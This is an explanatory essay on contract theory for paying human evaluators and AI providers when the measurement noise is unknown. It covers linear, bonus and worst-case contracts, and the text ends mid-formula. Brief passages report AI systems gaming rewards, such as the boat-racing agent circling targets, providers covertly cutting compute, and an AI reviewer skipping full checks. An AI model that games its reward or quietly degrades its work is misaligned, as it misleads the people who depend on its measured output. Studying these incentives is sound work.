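# Paying evaluators and AI providers when the noise in measured AI performance is unknown

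## The pay problem and the kinds of unknown noise

Companies that build AI systems pay people to grade, label and audit what those systems produce, and companies that buy AI services pay providers for output. In both cases, the company cannot see how much care or computing power went into the work. It sees only a score, such as the share of errors a reviewer caught, a rating, or a pass or fail on a test. The score measures quality imperfectly, and the company rarely knows how the measurement error is distributed. Setting pay under these conditions is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies pay for work the payer cannot observe.

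Suppose a reviewer checks short financial briefs drafted by an AI system. Her employer can't watch her read, so it has an auditor recheck a sample from each batch, scores the batch from 0 to 100 and pays her by the score. She averages 80 when she works carefully and 70 when she skims. A single batch can score well above or below her average because the sample may contain unusually easy or hard briefs and because the auditor makes mistakes, so her employer can tell very little from a score of 74 about whether she worked carefully.

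*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on almost exactly this task, with an AI model as the reviewer. The briefs gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and each draft had either no defect or one wrong figure planted by the experimenter. The reviewer's only tool showed one line of one company's statement at a time. A full check took nine lookups, so the number of lookups measured effort directly, a measure employers seldom have. When one draft in twenty had an error, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30 minutes. The model checked every line 54% of the time.

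### The model

The principal sets the pay rule, and the agent chooses a hidden effort x at a cost c(x), where each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The score is y = x + ε, where ε is the measurement noise. The principal pays the agent w(y), and the rule w is the contract.

The principal first announces w, and the agent accepts or rejects it. An agent who accepts then chooses x, which the principal cannot see. Next, ε is drawn at random, both sides see y, and the principal pays. Because pay has to depend on an imperfect sign of effort, the agent may do less than the principal would like, a problem economists call moral hazard.

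Apart from the notation, this is the standard model from Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. He warns against taking "effort" literally, because it covers any costly service, from a lawyer's to a chief executive's. His version fits AI work badly in one respect: the principal keeps the measured output, as a landowner keeps a harvest, whereas the reviewer's employer wants correct briefs and the score is only evidence about them. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, separates the value of effort to the principal from the signal that pay depends on, which suits evaluation better.

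The simplest contract is linear, w(y) = a + βy, which pays a fixed sum a plus β for every point of score. The slope β is the incentive strength. One more unit of effort raises the expected score by one point, so an agent who cares only about expected pay works until the next unit of effort would cost more than β.

### Who pays whom

The model covers a company and its human evaluators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies it to preference annotators, who mark which of two AI answers is better. The annotator chooses how good her labels will be, and the company can check them against an expert's or test them for consistency with each other. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains that paying reviewers of AI output for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI system improves, because a reviewer who approves everything is then nearly always right.

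The pay problem also arises between a buyer and an AI provider, where the hidden effort is mostly computing. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the provider picks a language model and a budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes, which providers count to meter use), and the buyer observes only the quality of the result. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) adds that a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell bad luck from deliberate degradation. The buyer can often choose how closely to look. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the buyer gets a coarse evaluation first and can then request a costly one.

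Current pricing does little about this. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that charging per token can reward providers for wordy output, and that a flat subscription can reward them for using a cheaper model. They cite the programming tool Claude Code, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator traced the drop to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. The changes also saved tokens and waiting time, so the episode is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

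The last relation is between a designer and an AI system in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scores well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat the reward function as a contract. Both assign values to outcomes, and both leave out what the drafter did not foresee or could not describe. Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded points, and the system learned to circle the point-earning targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models and argues that nobody can define the right reward for every prompt and answer.

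In this last relation, the pay is reward, a number in a training run that costs the designer no money. The system cannot refuse the contract, and it has no savings for a minimum wage to protect. Standard training pushes it towards a higher average reward, with no aversion to risk. The designer also sets its goal, so it has no separate goals of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that this looks like a critical difference from human agents, but argue that a conflict still arises because the system pursues the reward as written, which differs from what people wanted.

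Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen model an AI agent as maximising payment minus the cost of computing, and they acknowledge that this rests in part on conflating the agent with the firm that provides it. The assumption is natural for the firm. For a system in training, the closest equivalent to a cost of effort is a penalty on length or time, which the designer sets along with the reward. Random error in the reward then mostly slows learning, while systematic error trains the system towards the wrong behaviour.

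### Why noise makes incentives expensive

With people and firms, noise costs money by two routes. One is risk. A reviewer who dislikes uncertain income will want compensation for it, and the stronger the incentive, the more her income swings with luck. In the linear model with normally distributed noise of variance σ², Holmström puts the agent's position at

a + βx − c(x) − ½rβ²σ²,

where r measures her dislike of risk. The last term is the price of the risk she carries. Since she must come out no worse off than elsewhere, the principal ends up covering it. Adding the two sides' payoffs and choosing the best slope gives β = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises.

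For example, suppose c(x) = x²/2, so that c″ = 1, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. Without noise, the best slope is 1 and the two sides share a surplus of 0.5. If rσ² = 1, the best slope falls to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25. If rσ² = 4, the best slope falls to 0.2 and the surplus to 0.1.

The other way noise raises pay is through limited liability, the condition that pay can never drop below a floor, usually zero. Suppose the reviewer does not mind risk, care costs her $30 a batch, and a careful batch passes the audit 90% of the time against 60% for a careless one. Care raises her chance of passing by 30 percentage points, so a bonus for passing must be at least $100 to make care worthwhile. With a $100 bonus, she expects $90 for work that costs her $30, which leaves her a surplus of $60. An employer could recover that surplus by charging her $60 a batch, but limited liability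 rules out the charge. If the audit is noisier, so that careful batches pass 80% of the time and careless ones 70%, the bonus rises to $300, her expected pay to $240 and her surplus to $210.

Noise does no harm if the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses. Such an agent could pay a fixed sum for the job and keep everything the job yields, and would then choose the best level of effort in its own interest.

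Both calculations used facts about the noise that a real principal may not know, and the best contract can work poorly if those facts are slightly wrong. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example in which the agent can do nothing, take a moderate action at a cost of 1, or take a demanding action at a cost of 2. The moderate action brings the principal 1 or 7 with equal probability. The demanding action brings 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The optimal contract pays the agent 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average. Under that contract the agent nets 0.5 on average from either action, and is assumed to choose the demanding one because the principal prefers it. If the true probability is slightly below 5/6, the agent switches to the moderate action and the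 principal's average falls to 2.5.

### What can be unknown about the noise

In the mildest kind of ignorance, the principal trusts that the noise is normal and centred on zero but does not know its variance. In the example with c(x) = x²/2, a principal who believes rσ² is 1 when it is really 4 sets the slope at 0.5. This lowers the surplus from an attainable 0.1 to −0.125, which is worse than offering no incentive. The opposite mistake, believing rσ² is 4 when it is really 1, loses less surplus, yielding 0.16 where 0.25 was possible.

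The principal may instead not know the shape of the noise. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) calls a setting "ambiguous" when the principal knows the expected result of each action but nothing else about its distribution. The reviewer in the earlier example averages 80 with care and 70 without. If she earns a bonus for any score above 75 and the noise never exceeds 4 points, care always earns the bonus and skimming never does. If the noise is either +20 or −20 with equal odds, a careful batch scores 100 or 60 and a careless one 90 or 50, so she earns the bonus half the time either way and it gives her no reason to take care. A linear contract at $1 a point pays her $10 more on average for care in both cases, because expected linear pay depends only on the mean. The worst-case theorems in favour of linear pay start from this fact.

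Knowing the mean is a strong assumption, though. Zuo remarks that the results hold even if the score is biased, provided the principal knows the average score at each level of effort. The results therefore don't cover an unknown bias. If an auditor marks every batch 5 points too high, linear pay overpays by 5β but doesn't change the reviewer's effort. A bias that changes with effort does more damage. If the auditor notices only half of the improvements that extra care brings, a rate of $1 a point pays only 50 cents for each point of real improvement, and collecting more scores from the same auditor will not reveal the shortfall.

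Finally, the error may depend on what the agent does. A reviewer can learn which comments please the auditor and write more of them, which raises ε without improving the briefs. Stronger pay incentives also encourage more of these comments, so the error is no longer noise in the ordinary sense.

A related literature studies uncertainty about the agent's possible actions instead of about noise. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises a result of Carroll (2015) in which the principal knows some of the actions open to the agent and allows that there may be others. Linear contracts are also best in the worst case there, but the proof concerns hidden actions and does not directly cover a noisy auditor.

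It also matters who knows the distribution of the noise. In Holmström's model, the principal and agent hold the same beliefs about the noise, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do. In Zuo's main model, only the agent knows the true distribution, so the agent will exploit any weakness in the pay rule. This seems to fit an AI provider that has run its own product through thousands of tests, but a newly hired annotator probably knows less about the audit than the company does. Zuo also studies teams of agents who do not know the distribution and plan for the worst case. If even one agent's contract is not linear (a linear contract may include a fixed sum), the only equilibrium that holds under every possible distribution is one in which nobody works.

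### How to rank contracts when the noise is unknown

The ambiguity set is the collection of noise distributions that the principal considers possible. Suppose it contains two distributions, low noise and high noise, and the principal is choosing among three contracts. The payoffs in the table are invented and given in dollars per batch.

| Contract | Low noise | High noise | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
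|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bonus | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium bonus | 70 | 25 | 47.5 | 25 | 30 |
| Small bonus | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A principal who assigns probabilities to the two cases and maximises the average is using a known-distribution design, which economists call Bayesian when the probabilities range over several distributions. The bonus that is best on average depends on the chance of low noise. It is the small bonus when that chance is below a third, the medium bonus when it is between a third and about 45%, and the large bonus at even odds.

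Worst-case design doesn't require odds, because it compares contracts only by their guarantees. A contract's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff over the ambiguity set. Worst-case design selects the small bonus because its guarantee is 40.

A contract's regret is how much less it earns than the best contract for the actual noise level. Under low noise, the best contract earns 100 and the small bonus falls 60 short. Under high noise, the best contract earns 40 and the large bonus earns nothing, so it falls 40 short. The medium bonus never falls more than 30 short. It therefore has the smallest worst-case regret and is the minimax regret choice.

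Several of these terms have more than one meaning. "Minimax" means making the largest value of something as small as possible, and authors apply it to both losses and regret. Minimax loss is worst-case design with the sign reversed and leads to the small bonus in the table, while minimax regret leads to the medium one. "Worst case" can also refer to a ratio. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that Hurwicz and Shapiro, who found an early argument for linear sharing, judged a contract by its lowest ratio to the first best, the result attainable if effort were visible. Computer scientists use "regret" differently again. In the learning problems that Dütting and colleagues survey, the principal posts a new contract each round, and regret is the total shortfall over all rounds against the best single contract in hindsight.

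## The case for assuming a noise distribution

If an employer can specify how likely each audit score is when a reviewer takes care and when he doesn't, she can calculate the cheapest pay rule that makes care worthwhile for him. Classical contract theory mostly works this way. The argument for it is that individual scores carry information that their average leaves out, and the employer needs a distribution to tell which scores are good evidence of effort and which are mostly luck. Without one, she may spend part of her budget rewarding scores that a careless reviewer gets just as often.

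### The best slope under normal noise

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) combines normal noise, linear pay and an agent with exponential utility, which makes the best contract easy to compute. The agent's utility from an income w is −exp(−rw), where r is her risk aversion. If w is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, her expected utility is the same as from a guaranteed payment of m − ½rv. Her pay under a linear contract has variance β²σ², so the risk term in Holmström's formula is ½rβ²σ².

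If effort x costs her kx²/2 and each unit of it is worth 1 to the principal, she chooses x = β/k and the total surplus is

β/k − β²/(2k) − ½rβ²σ².

Setting the derivative in β to zero gives the best slope:

β = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

At that slope the surplus is β/(2k). With r, k and σ² all equal to 1, this gives the earlier slope of 0.5 and surplus of 0.25. The effort is worth 0.5 to the principal, and the agent's work and risk each cost 0.125. The fixed sum a only determines how the principal and agent divide the surplus.

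The formula uses only the variance of the noise. It also shows how the surplus grows with more data. If the principal bases pay on the average of n independent scores, the variance falls to σ²/n, and with the other parameters set to 1, the surplus becomes 0.5 − 0.5/(n + 1). The surplus is 0.4 with four scores and 0.45 with nine, compared with 0.5 if she could observe effort directly.

### Paying for evidence of effort

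Linear pay rewards every extra point equally, but some points may be better evidence of care than others. Suppose an auditor scores each batch 0, 1 or 2. Care costs the reviewer 1, she doesn't mind risk, and her pay can't fall below zero. The likelihood ratio in the table is the probability of a score with care divided by its probability without care.

| Score | With care | Without care | Likelihood ratio | Bonus contract | Linear contract |
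|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Dütting and colleagues explain that with only two levels of effort, the optimal contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which here is a score of 2. Care raises the probability of that score by 0.3, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.3, or 3.33, and a careful reviewer earns 1.67 on average. Under a linear contract, expected pay depends on the mean score, which care raises from 0.8 to 1.4. The slope must therefore be at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, and a careful reviewer earns 2.33 on average. Both contracts pay the same for a score of 2, but the linear one also pays 1.67 for a score of 1. Careful and careless reviewers get that score equally often, so paying for it does not encourage care.

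With a risk-averse agent and no floor on pay, the best contract spreads incentives over more scores. Holmström gives the condition

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ(1 − f₀(y)/f₁(y)),

where u is the agent's utility from money, f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of the score with and without effort, and the constants λ and μ make her just willing to take the job and to work. If her utility is logarithmic, 1/u′ is simply her pay. In the three-score example she then gets λ − 3μ for a 0, λ for a 1 and λ + 0.6μ for a 2. The deduction for a 0 is five times the bonus for a 2, because a 0 is stronger evidence of skimming than a 2 is of care. Holmström finds it surprising that pay should follow the rules of statistical inference, since the principal already knows which effort her contract will induce and has nothing left to infer.

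By the same reasoning, known as the informativeness principle, a second signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the score already gives, however noisy it is. Holmström (1979) used a result of this kind to explain why contracts rely so heavily on imperfect information. For example, other reviewers' scores on similar briefs carry such information because they help show whether the briefs were hard, although comparing colleagues can also discourage them from helping each other.

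A noisy signal helps only if the principal weights it properly, which requires knowing how noisy it is. In the linear case with r, k and σ² equal to 1, a single auditor gives a surplus of 0.25. Suppose a second auditor has independent errors with a variance of 4. Weighting the two 80 to 20, in inverse proportion to their variances, reduces the combined variance to 0.8 and raises the surplus to 0.28. A plain average has a variance of 1.25 and lowers the surplus to 0.22. A principal who doesn't know the variances can't tell whether averaging in the second auditor will help or hurt.

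Dütting and colleagues describe a method for cases where the agent has more than two options. It solves one linear program per action to find the smallest expected payment that makes that action the agent's best choice, and the principal then picks the most profitable action. Some of these programs have no solution. For example, if a reviewer could read closely on half her days, skim on the rest, and get the same distribution of scores as she would by reading at a moderate pace every day, with less effort on average, then no pay rule can make the moderate pace her best choice. An employer who knows the distributions can learn this before spending anything.

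All of this depends on the score probabilities, which the employer may have wrong. Suppose careful work actually gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the mean is still 1.4. Under the bonus contract, a reviewer now nets 0.33 by working carefully and 0.67 by skimming, so she skims. Linear pay leaves her as willing to work carefully as before, because her expected pay depends only on the mean score.

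A defender of stated distributions can answer that the employer should have given the second distribution some probability p from the start. Suppose care is worth 4 to her and the reviewer knows which distribution is true. The 3.33 bonus earns the employer 2.33 − 3p on average, while linear pay earns 1.67 under either distribution. A bonus of 5 for a score of 2 makes care worthwhile under both distributions and earns 1.5 + 0.5p. The 3.33 bonus is best if p is below 22%, the bonus of 5 is best if p is above a third, and linear pay beats every other contract in between. An employer using Bayesian reasoning can therefore also favor linear pay, but she needs a value for p and may have little to base one on.

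Likelihood-ratio pay can also fall as the score rises. Holmström describes a noise distribution with two humps, one for good times and one for bad. A fairly high score may then be a sign that times were good and the agent slacked, so the optimal contract pays less for it than for some lower score. A reviewer on such a contract could earn more by letting a few errors through. Theorists usually avoid this by assuming that the likelihood ratio rises with the score, or by allowing the agent to destroy output, in which case they need only consider contracts whose pay never falls as the score rises. Holmström concedes that the basic model can't explain why piece rates are so common, since the jobs that use them are unlikely to have similar likelihood ratios.

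### Extreme penalties and the tails

Knowing the noise distribution can sometimes remove the cost of risk. Suppose careful batches average 80, careless ones average 70, and the noise never exceeds 4 points. Only a careless reviewer can then score below 76, so the employer can pay a flat wage and attach a harsh penalty to any score below that. A careful reviewer never pays the penalty and so bears no risk.

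Normal noise is unbounded, so any score is possible at any level of effort. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) nevertheless gives conditions under which contracts on observable outcomes come arbitrarily close to the result with visible effort. Its construction for normal noise, as Holmström describes it, pays a fixed wage above a cutoff and imposes a fixed penalty below it. The principal approaches the visible-effort result by lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty together.

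Suppose effort raises the mean score from 0 to 1, the noise has variance 1 and effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit. With the cutoff at −2, a careful agent fails about once in 740 tries and a careless one about once in 44. A penalty of 47 units makes effort worthwhile and lowers the careful agent's utility by 0.063 on average. With the cutoff at −4, the careful agent fails once in 3.5 million tries and the careless one once in about 32,000. The penalty must then be about 32,000 units, but the careful agent's average loss from it falls to 0.009. This loss approaches zero as the cutoff is lowered further, so the principal has to compensate her for almost no risk.

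The construction works because very low scores under normal noise are overwhelming evidence of low effort. In this example, a score of y is exp(½ − y) times more likely without effort than with it, or 33 times at y = −3 and 245 times at y = −5. The construction also requires an agent who can bear unlimited losses, so limited liability rules it out for most people and firms.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the tails. Suppose the noise instead has a Laplace distribution with the same variance, so its density falls off exponentially on both sides. Any negative score, however low, is then about 4.1 times as likely without effort as with it. Lowering the cutoff no longer helps, and the average cost to a careful agent stays at 0.32. If the principal uses the contract she designed for normal noise with the cutoff at −4, a careful agent fails about once in 2,350 tries and loses an average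 of 13.5 units per try, for work that costs her 1 unit. An agent who knows this will refuse the job. The principal would need thousands of scores from careful work to see even one that low, so she can hardly know how often such scores occur.

Holmström calls the penalty contract extremely unrealistic, and he and Milgrom took it as a reason to change the model. Mirrlees's agent chooses effort once, before seeing any results. A real salesperson on a monthly bonus can see her running total, and she can put off sales until next month if she has already made her target or has no hope of making it. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent makes or misses a sale in each period and chooses effort each time after seeing all earlier results. The principal could base pay on the whole history, but if the agent has exponential utility and the cost of effort is financial, the best contract gives the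 same bonus for every sale, so total pay is linear in total sales. In the continuous-time version, total output is normally distributed with a fixed variance, as in Mirrlees's example, and the best slope is β = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

They attribute the linearity partly to the agent's wide choice of strategies, which lets her exploit complicated rules. A reviewer who sees her audit results week by week has much the same opportunity. The principal in this model knows the noise distribution, so the argument for linear pay does not depend on ignorance of the noise. The principal still needs the variance to set the slope.

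### Learning the distribution from data

Principals who don't know these distributions can run a trial to find out. In the three-score example this is fairly cheap. If careful work gives a 0 one time in ten, the chance of seeing none in 29 careful batches is under 5%, so about 30 batches provide much of the evidence needed to tell the two distributions apart. The employer must know that the reviewers in the trial worked carefully, so she could pay them by the hour and watch them, or count their lookups as the experimenter did in *Counting the Bandages*.

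Sometimes the method of checking largely determines the distribution. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes giving an annotator some items twice and counting how often her two labels agree. In its model, the labels of an annotator who attends to a share η of the items agree with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. If the repeated items are independent, the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution, and only δ is left to estimate. With δ at 0.1, full attention gives 95% agreement, half attention 72.5% and pure guessing 50%.

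More data about each piece of work can also make the details of the contract matter less. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a principal who sees n independent signals of a single action, such as n scans of a widget. The agent is risk-averse and chooses from a finite list of actions, and pay has a lower limit, which excludes Mirrlees's penalties. They compare the cost of inducing the desired action with its cost under perfect monitoring. Under the best contract, the gap is

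exp(−nD + o(n)),

where o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the signals from a cheaper action and those from the desired one, taken for the cheaper action that is hardest to detect. It measures how fast evidence against that action accumulates. For normal signals with means 0 and 1 and variance 1, D is 0.5. For the first pair of distributions in the three-score example, it is 0.37.

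A pass/fail contract with two wage levels achieves the same exponential rate, provided the cutoff is lenient. With many signals, a careless agent almost always fails even an easy test, so the main remaining risk is that a careful agent fails. The principal should therefore set the cutoff just above what carelessness would produce. Linear pay does much worse. Its gap shrinks no faster than 1/n because the agent's income still moves with every small fluctuation in the average.

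Frick and colleagues work out an example with normally distributed signals in which perfect monitoring would cost 16.1. By their formulas, with 20 signals, linear pay costs 0.65 more than perfect monitoring, while the pass/fail contract costs less than 0.004 more. Linear pay is cheaper than the pass/fail contract only when there are very few signals.

The result rests on the assumption that the principal knows the signal distributions, so it does not show that she can learn them. It does suggest that she needs to know less about them when she has many signals. If the noise is normal, she only has to check whether the average score exceeds a cutoff. The average of many independent scores is close to its mean whatever the shape of the noise, so a cutoff between the mean scores for careless and careful work will still separate the two, though it may take more scores. An error that all the scores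 share, such as a harsh auditor's bias, does not average out.

The advantage of pass/fail pay also depends on effort coming in distinct steps. An annotator can instead be slightly less attentive, which is hard to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that when quality varies continuously, the gap under pass/fail pay shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), while under linear pay it shrinks as 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. At n = 100, these rates are about 0.047 and 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the job. Linear pay is therefore the better simple contract when attention varies continuously, even if the principal knows the noise.

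A principal may instead know neither the noise nor the agent's options and have to learn while paying. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, analyse this problem over T rounds with m outcome categories. The principal sees which outcome occurs and knows what each is worth to her, but does not know the agent's possible actions, their costs or their outcome probabilities. The best achievable worst-case regret, her total shortfall against the best fixed contract, is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For two outcomes this is T^(2/3), whereas the closest earlier general method guaranteed only T^(4/5).

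Learning is hard because a tiny change in pay can switch the agent to another action and change profit abruptly, so trying a grid of contracts may miss the good ones. The method uses the one regularity that self-interested behaviour guarantees, which is that (P(f) − P(g))·(f − g) is never negative for any two contracts f and g, where P(f) lists the outcome probabilities under payments f. Loosely, outcomes become more likely overall when the principal pays more for them. This lets the method search a smoother space with m − 1 dimensions. The matching lower bound comes from a family of cases that each differ from a common baseline only in the cost of one action. Each difference can be detected only under a narrow range of contracts.

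The shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/(m+1)), where T is the number of rounds and m the number of possible outcomes. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10^(m+1) rounds, or 1,000 rounds with two outcomes, 10,000 with three and a million with five. A principal who knows the distribution gains from a finer score, because it can only add information, but one who must learn from scratch needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same shortfall for each extra category. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 categories. The guarantee also assumes a fresh agent each round and behaviour that stays the same over time. An AI provider that keeps updating its model violates this assumption, and so does an annotator who works slowly now to get easier terms later.

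Ai and colleagues note that structure can speed up learning, and linear pay is one such structure. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) considers a principal who pays linearly for several tasks but doesn't know what each is worth to her. She can regress her benefit on the measured scores, but measurement error biases the estimates towards zero. Zuo corrects the bias by using the contract as an instrument, a variable that shifts effort but is unrelated to the noise. If agents respond differently enough to the same terms, total regret is proportional to the number of tasks, up to logarithmic factors, instead of growing as a power of T. The method assumes that each score is right on average and that the principal's benefit is linear in effort, but it doesn't estimate the shape of the noise.

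## The case for designing against the worst noise

An employer who can't estimate the distribution of scores can instead look for a contract that works tolerably under every distribution they consider possible. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, defends this approach on the grounds that designers can plausibly know only so much. Hardly any employer could write down the score densities and the utility function that likelihood-ratio pay requires, and explicit performance contracts don't contain likelihood ratios. Carroll concludes that models meant to explain real contracts, or to help people write them, should assume that designers lack this knowledge.

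Carroll describes an auction that fails because the seller doesn't design for the worst case. Two bidders each know what an object is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller believes that their values are identical half the time and unrelated otherwise. The higher bidder pays her full bid, which would normally tempt her to bid low. To prevent this, the seller requires each bidder to accept a side bet that pays her 1 if the two bids match and costs her 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, while a dishonest one always loses it, so the seller collects the object's whole value. But if the values match only 40% of the time, an honest bidder would lose 0.2 on average, so she stays away.

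Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, want mechanisms to be portable, meaning that they keep working outside the environment their designer had in mind. They measure a mechanism's portability by its guarantee, and define an environment's potential as the most that any mechanism could earn there. No guarantee can exceed any environment's potential, so a mechanism whose guarantee equals the potential of some environment has the highest guarantee possible. Brooks and Du expect the hardest environments to be fairly simple, because complicated links between the bidders' information, as in Carroll's auction, give the designer something to exploit. A mechanism built for a simple environment should then be simple too.

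Brooks and Du's theory deals with private information, mostly in auctions and trade, so only the reasoning carries over to hidden effort. They also describe weaknesses of the worst-case criterion. Suppose one mechanism earns 1 everywhere, and another earns 2 everywhere except in one odd environment, where it earns 0. The criterion selects the first, though a sensible designer might not. Brooks and Du therefore use the criterion to find promising designs, and they advise checking whether the worst environment is believable. Some of these designs allocate an indivisible object by a lottery with carefully tuned odds, which a real seller may be unable to commit to. They also admit that they have no general definition of simplicity, although half of their argument depends on it.

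### When the employer knows only the averages

Consider again the reviewer who averages 80 with care and 70 without, and suppose care costs her $30 a batch. Her employer knows the two averages and knows that scores run from 0 to 100, but knows nothing else about the noise. Linear pay has the same expected value at effort x under every distribution with these averages, because

E[a + βy | x] = a + βE[y | x].

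At $3 a point she expects $240 with care and $210 without, and the $30 difference just covers her cost.

To test whether another contract could do this for less, suppose every batch scores either 0 or 100. Averages of 80 and 70 then mean that a careful batch scores 100 with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.7. Care raises the chance of a 100 by 0.1, so the contract must pay at least $300 more for a 100 than for a 0, and a careful reviewer expects at least $240. Payments for scores in between make no difference because those scores never occur. Any contract that motivates care under all possible noise must therefore pay a careful reviewer at least $240 on average in this case, and $3 a point motivates care for exactly $240 on average whatever the noise.

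*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proved in general that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one when the principal knows only the averages. Zuo gives a shorter proof for a single score, which compares any contract with the straight line through its payments for the lowest and highest possible scores. Under all-or-nothing noise, the contract and the line pay the same on average at every level of effort, so the agent makes the same choice and the principal earns the same profit. The line earns that profit under all other noise too, but the original contract may earn less, so the line's guarantee is at least as high. The principal can then drop any payment for a score of zero, since a fixed sum doesn't encourage effort. If the line slopes downwards, it rewards bad work, and the principal does better by paying nothing.

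This proof doesn't extend directly to several scores, such as one for errors caught and another for false alarms avoided. Many distributions then put all their weight on extreme scores and still have the right averages, so there is no single distribution to build the line from. Zuo instead uses the concave envelope of the contract. At each level of effort, the envelope gives the most the agent could earn on average under any noise with the right mean.

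An example with one score illustrates the idea. Suppose effort is measured by the average score x it produces, costs the agent x²/200 dollars, and is worth $1 a point to the principal. Suppose also that the contract pays a $45 bonus for any score of 75 or more. Its envelope rises from zero by 60 cents a point until it reaches $45 at a score of 75, then stays flat. The envelope exceeds the agent's cost by the most at an effort of 60, where one more point of effort costs 60 cents. A linear contract at 60 cents a point therefore induces an effort of 60 and pays $36, leaving the principal $24.

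Now suppose that an effort of 60 gives a score of 75 four times in five and 0 otherwise. The bonus contract also pays $36 on average at that effort. No other effort could leave the agent better off, because the envelope already allows for the most favourable noise. She chooses 60, and the principal again earns $24. The linear contract earns the principal $24 under any noise, but the bonus contract can earn much less. If scores equal effort up to 74, and any higher effort gives either a 74 or a 100, the bonus never covers the cost of earning it, so the agent does nothing.

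With several scores, a plane replaces the line. Zuo finds the combination of efforts at which the gap between the envelope and the cost is widest, and takes the plane that touches the envelope there. Its slopes equal the marginal costs of the tasks, so a contract with those slopes induces the same efforts. Zuo then constructs noise that produces only scores at which the plane touches the original contract. Under that noise, the two contracts earn the principal the same profit, and the rest of the argument is as before. The resulting contract pays a separate rate for each score.

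The theorem gives the form of the contract, but the principal still has to choose the rates. Zuo shows that this is easy when doubling every effort multiplies the total cost by 2ᵏ. Expected linear pay is then k times the agent's cost, so the principal should choose the efforts that maximise value minus k times cost. In the example, k is 2, the best effort is 50, and a rate of 50 cents a point guarantees the principal $25.

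Zuo also considers several principals who share one agent, as when several buyers pay the same AI provider. Zuo proves that for any set of contracts the principals might offer, some set of linear contracts, possibly with fixed sums added, guarantees every principal at least as much. The theorem doesn't show that buyers who each pursue their own interest will settle on such contracts.

*Robust Contract Designs* reaches a similar result with a different ambiguity set. The firm knows that the parameters of the output distribution lie within an ellipsoid, and the agent's incentives must hold for every parameter value inside it. If the agent is risk-neutral, only a base payment plus a fixed share of output meets this requirement. If she is risk-averse and her utility is piecewise linear, the best contract is piecewise linear too, with commission rates that rise in steps.

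The mean-only theorem relies on noise that is often hard to believe. All-or-nothing scores are natural if the auditor rechecks a single brief, but they make little sense if each score averages fifty. An employer who has seen a few dozen scores between 65 and 90 also has good reason to rule them out, which can save a lot of money. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* notes that when the lowest possible score is above zero, the best contract pays only for points above it. If the reviewer's scores never fall below 60, paying $3 for each point above 60 motivates care at an expected cost of $60. If the noise never exceeds 4 points, a $30 bonus for scoring at least 76 is enough. Most of the $240 therefore protects against scores close to zero.

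### When the agent sees the noise first

In the mean-only theorem, the agent chooses her effort before the noise occurs. But a real reviewer may notice that a batch is easy before deciding how closely to read it, and an AI provider can look at a query before deciding how much computing to use. *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016) studies an agent who privately sees a shock ε, then chooses effort x at cost c(x) and produces y = x + ε. The principal receives y and pays according to it. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative. The principal knows that the shock averages zero and never falls below some number a < 0, but assumes no upper limit.

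A linear contract makes the agent choose the same effort after every shock, because an extra unit of effort always brings the same extra pay. Carroll and Meng call contracts with this property reliable. A straight line is an expensive way to achieve it, though. Pay can't fall below zero even if the agent has the worst shock and does nothing, so the line must start at y = a, and it then overpays everyone who works. The principal can instead pay nothing for low scores that a working agent never gets. The cheapest reliable way to induce effort x is

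w(y) = max{c′(x)(y − a) + c(x) − c′(x)x, 0}.

Under this contract, an agent with the worst possible shock is just willing to work. The principal's expected profit is

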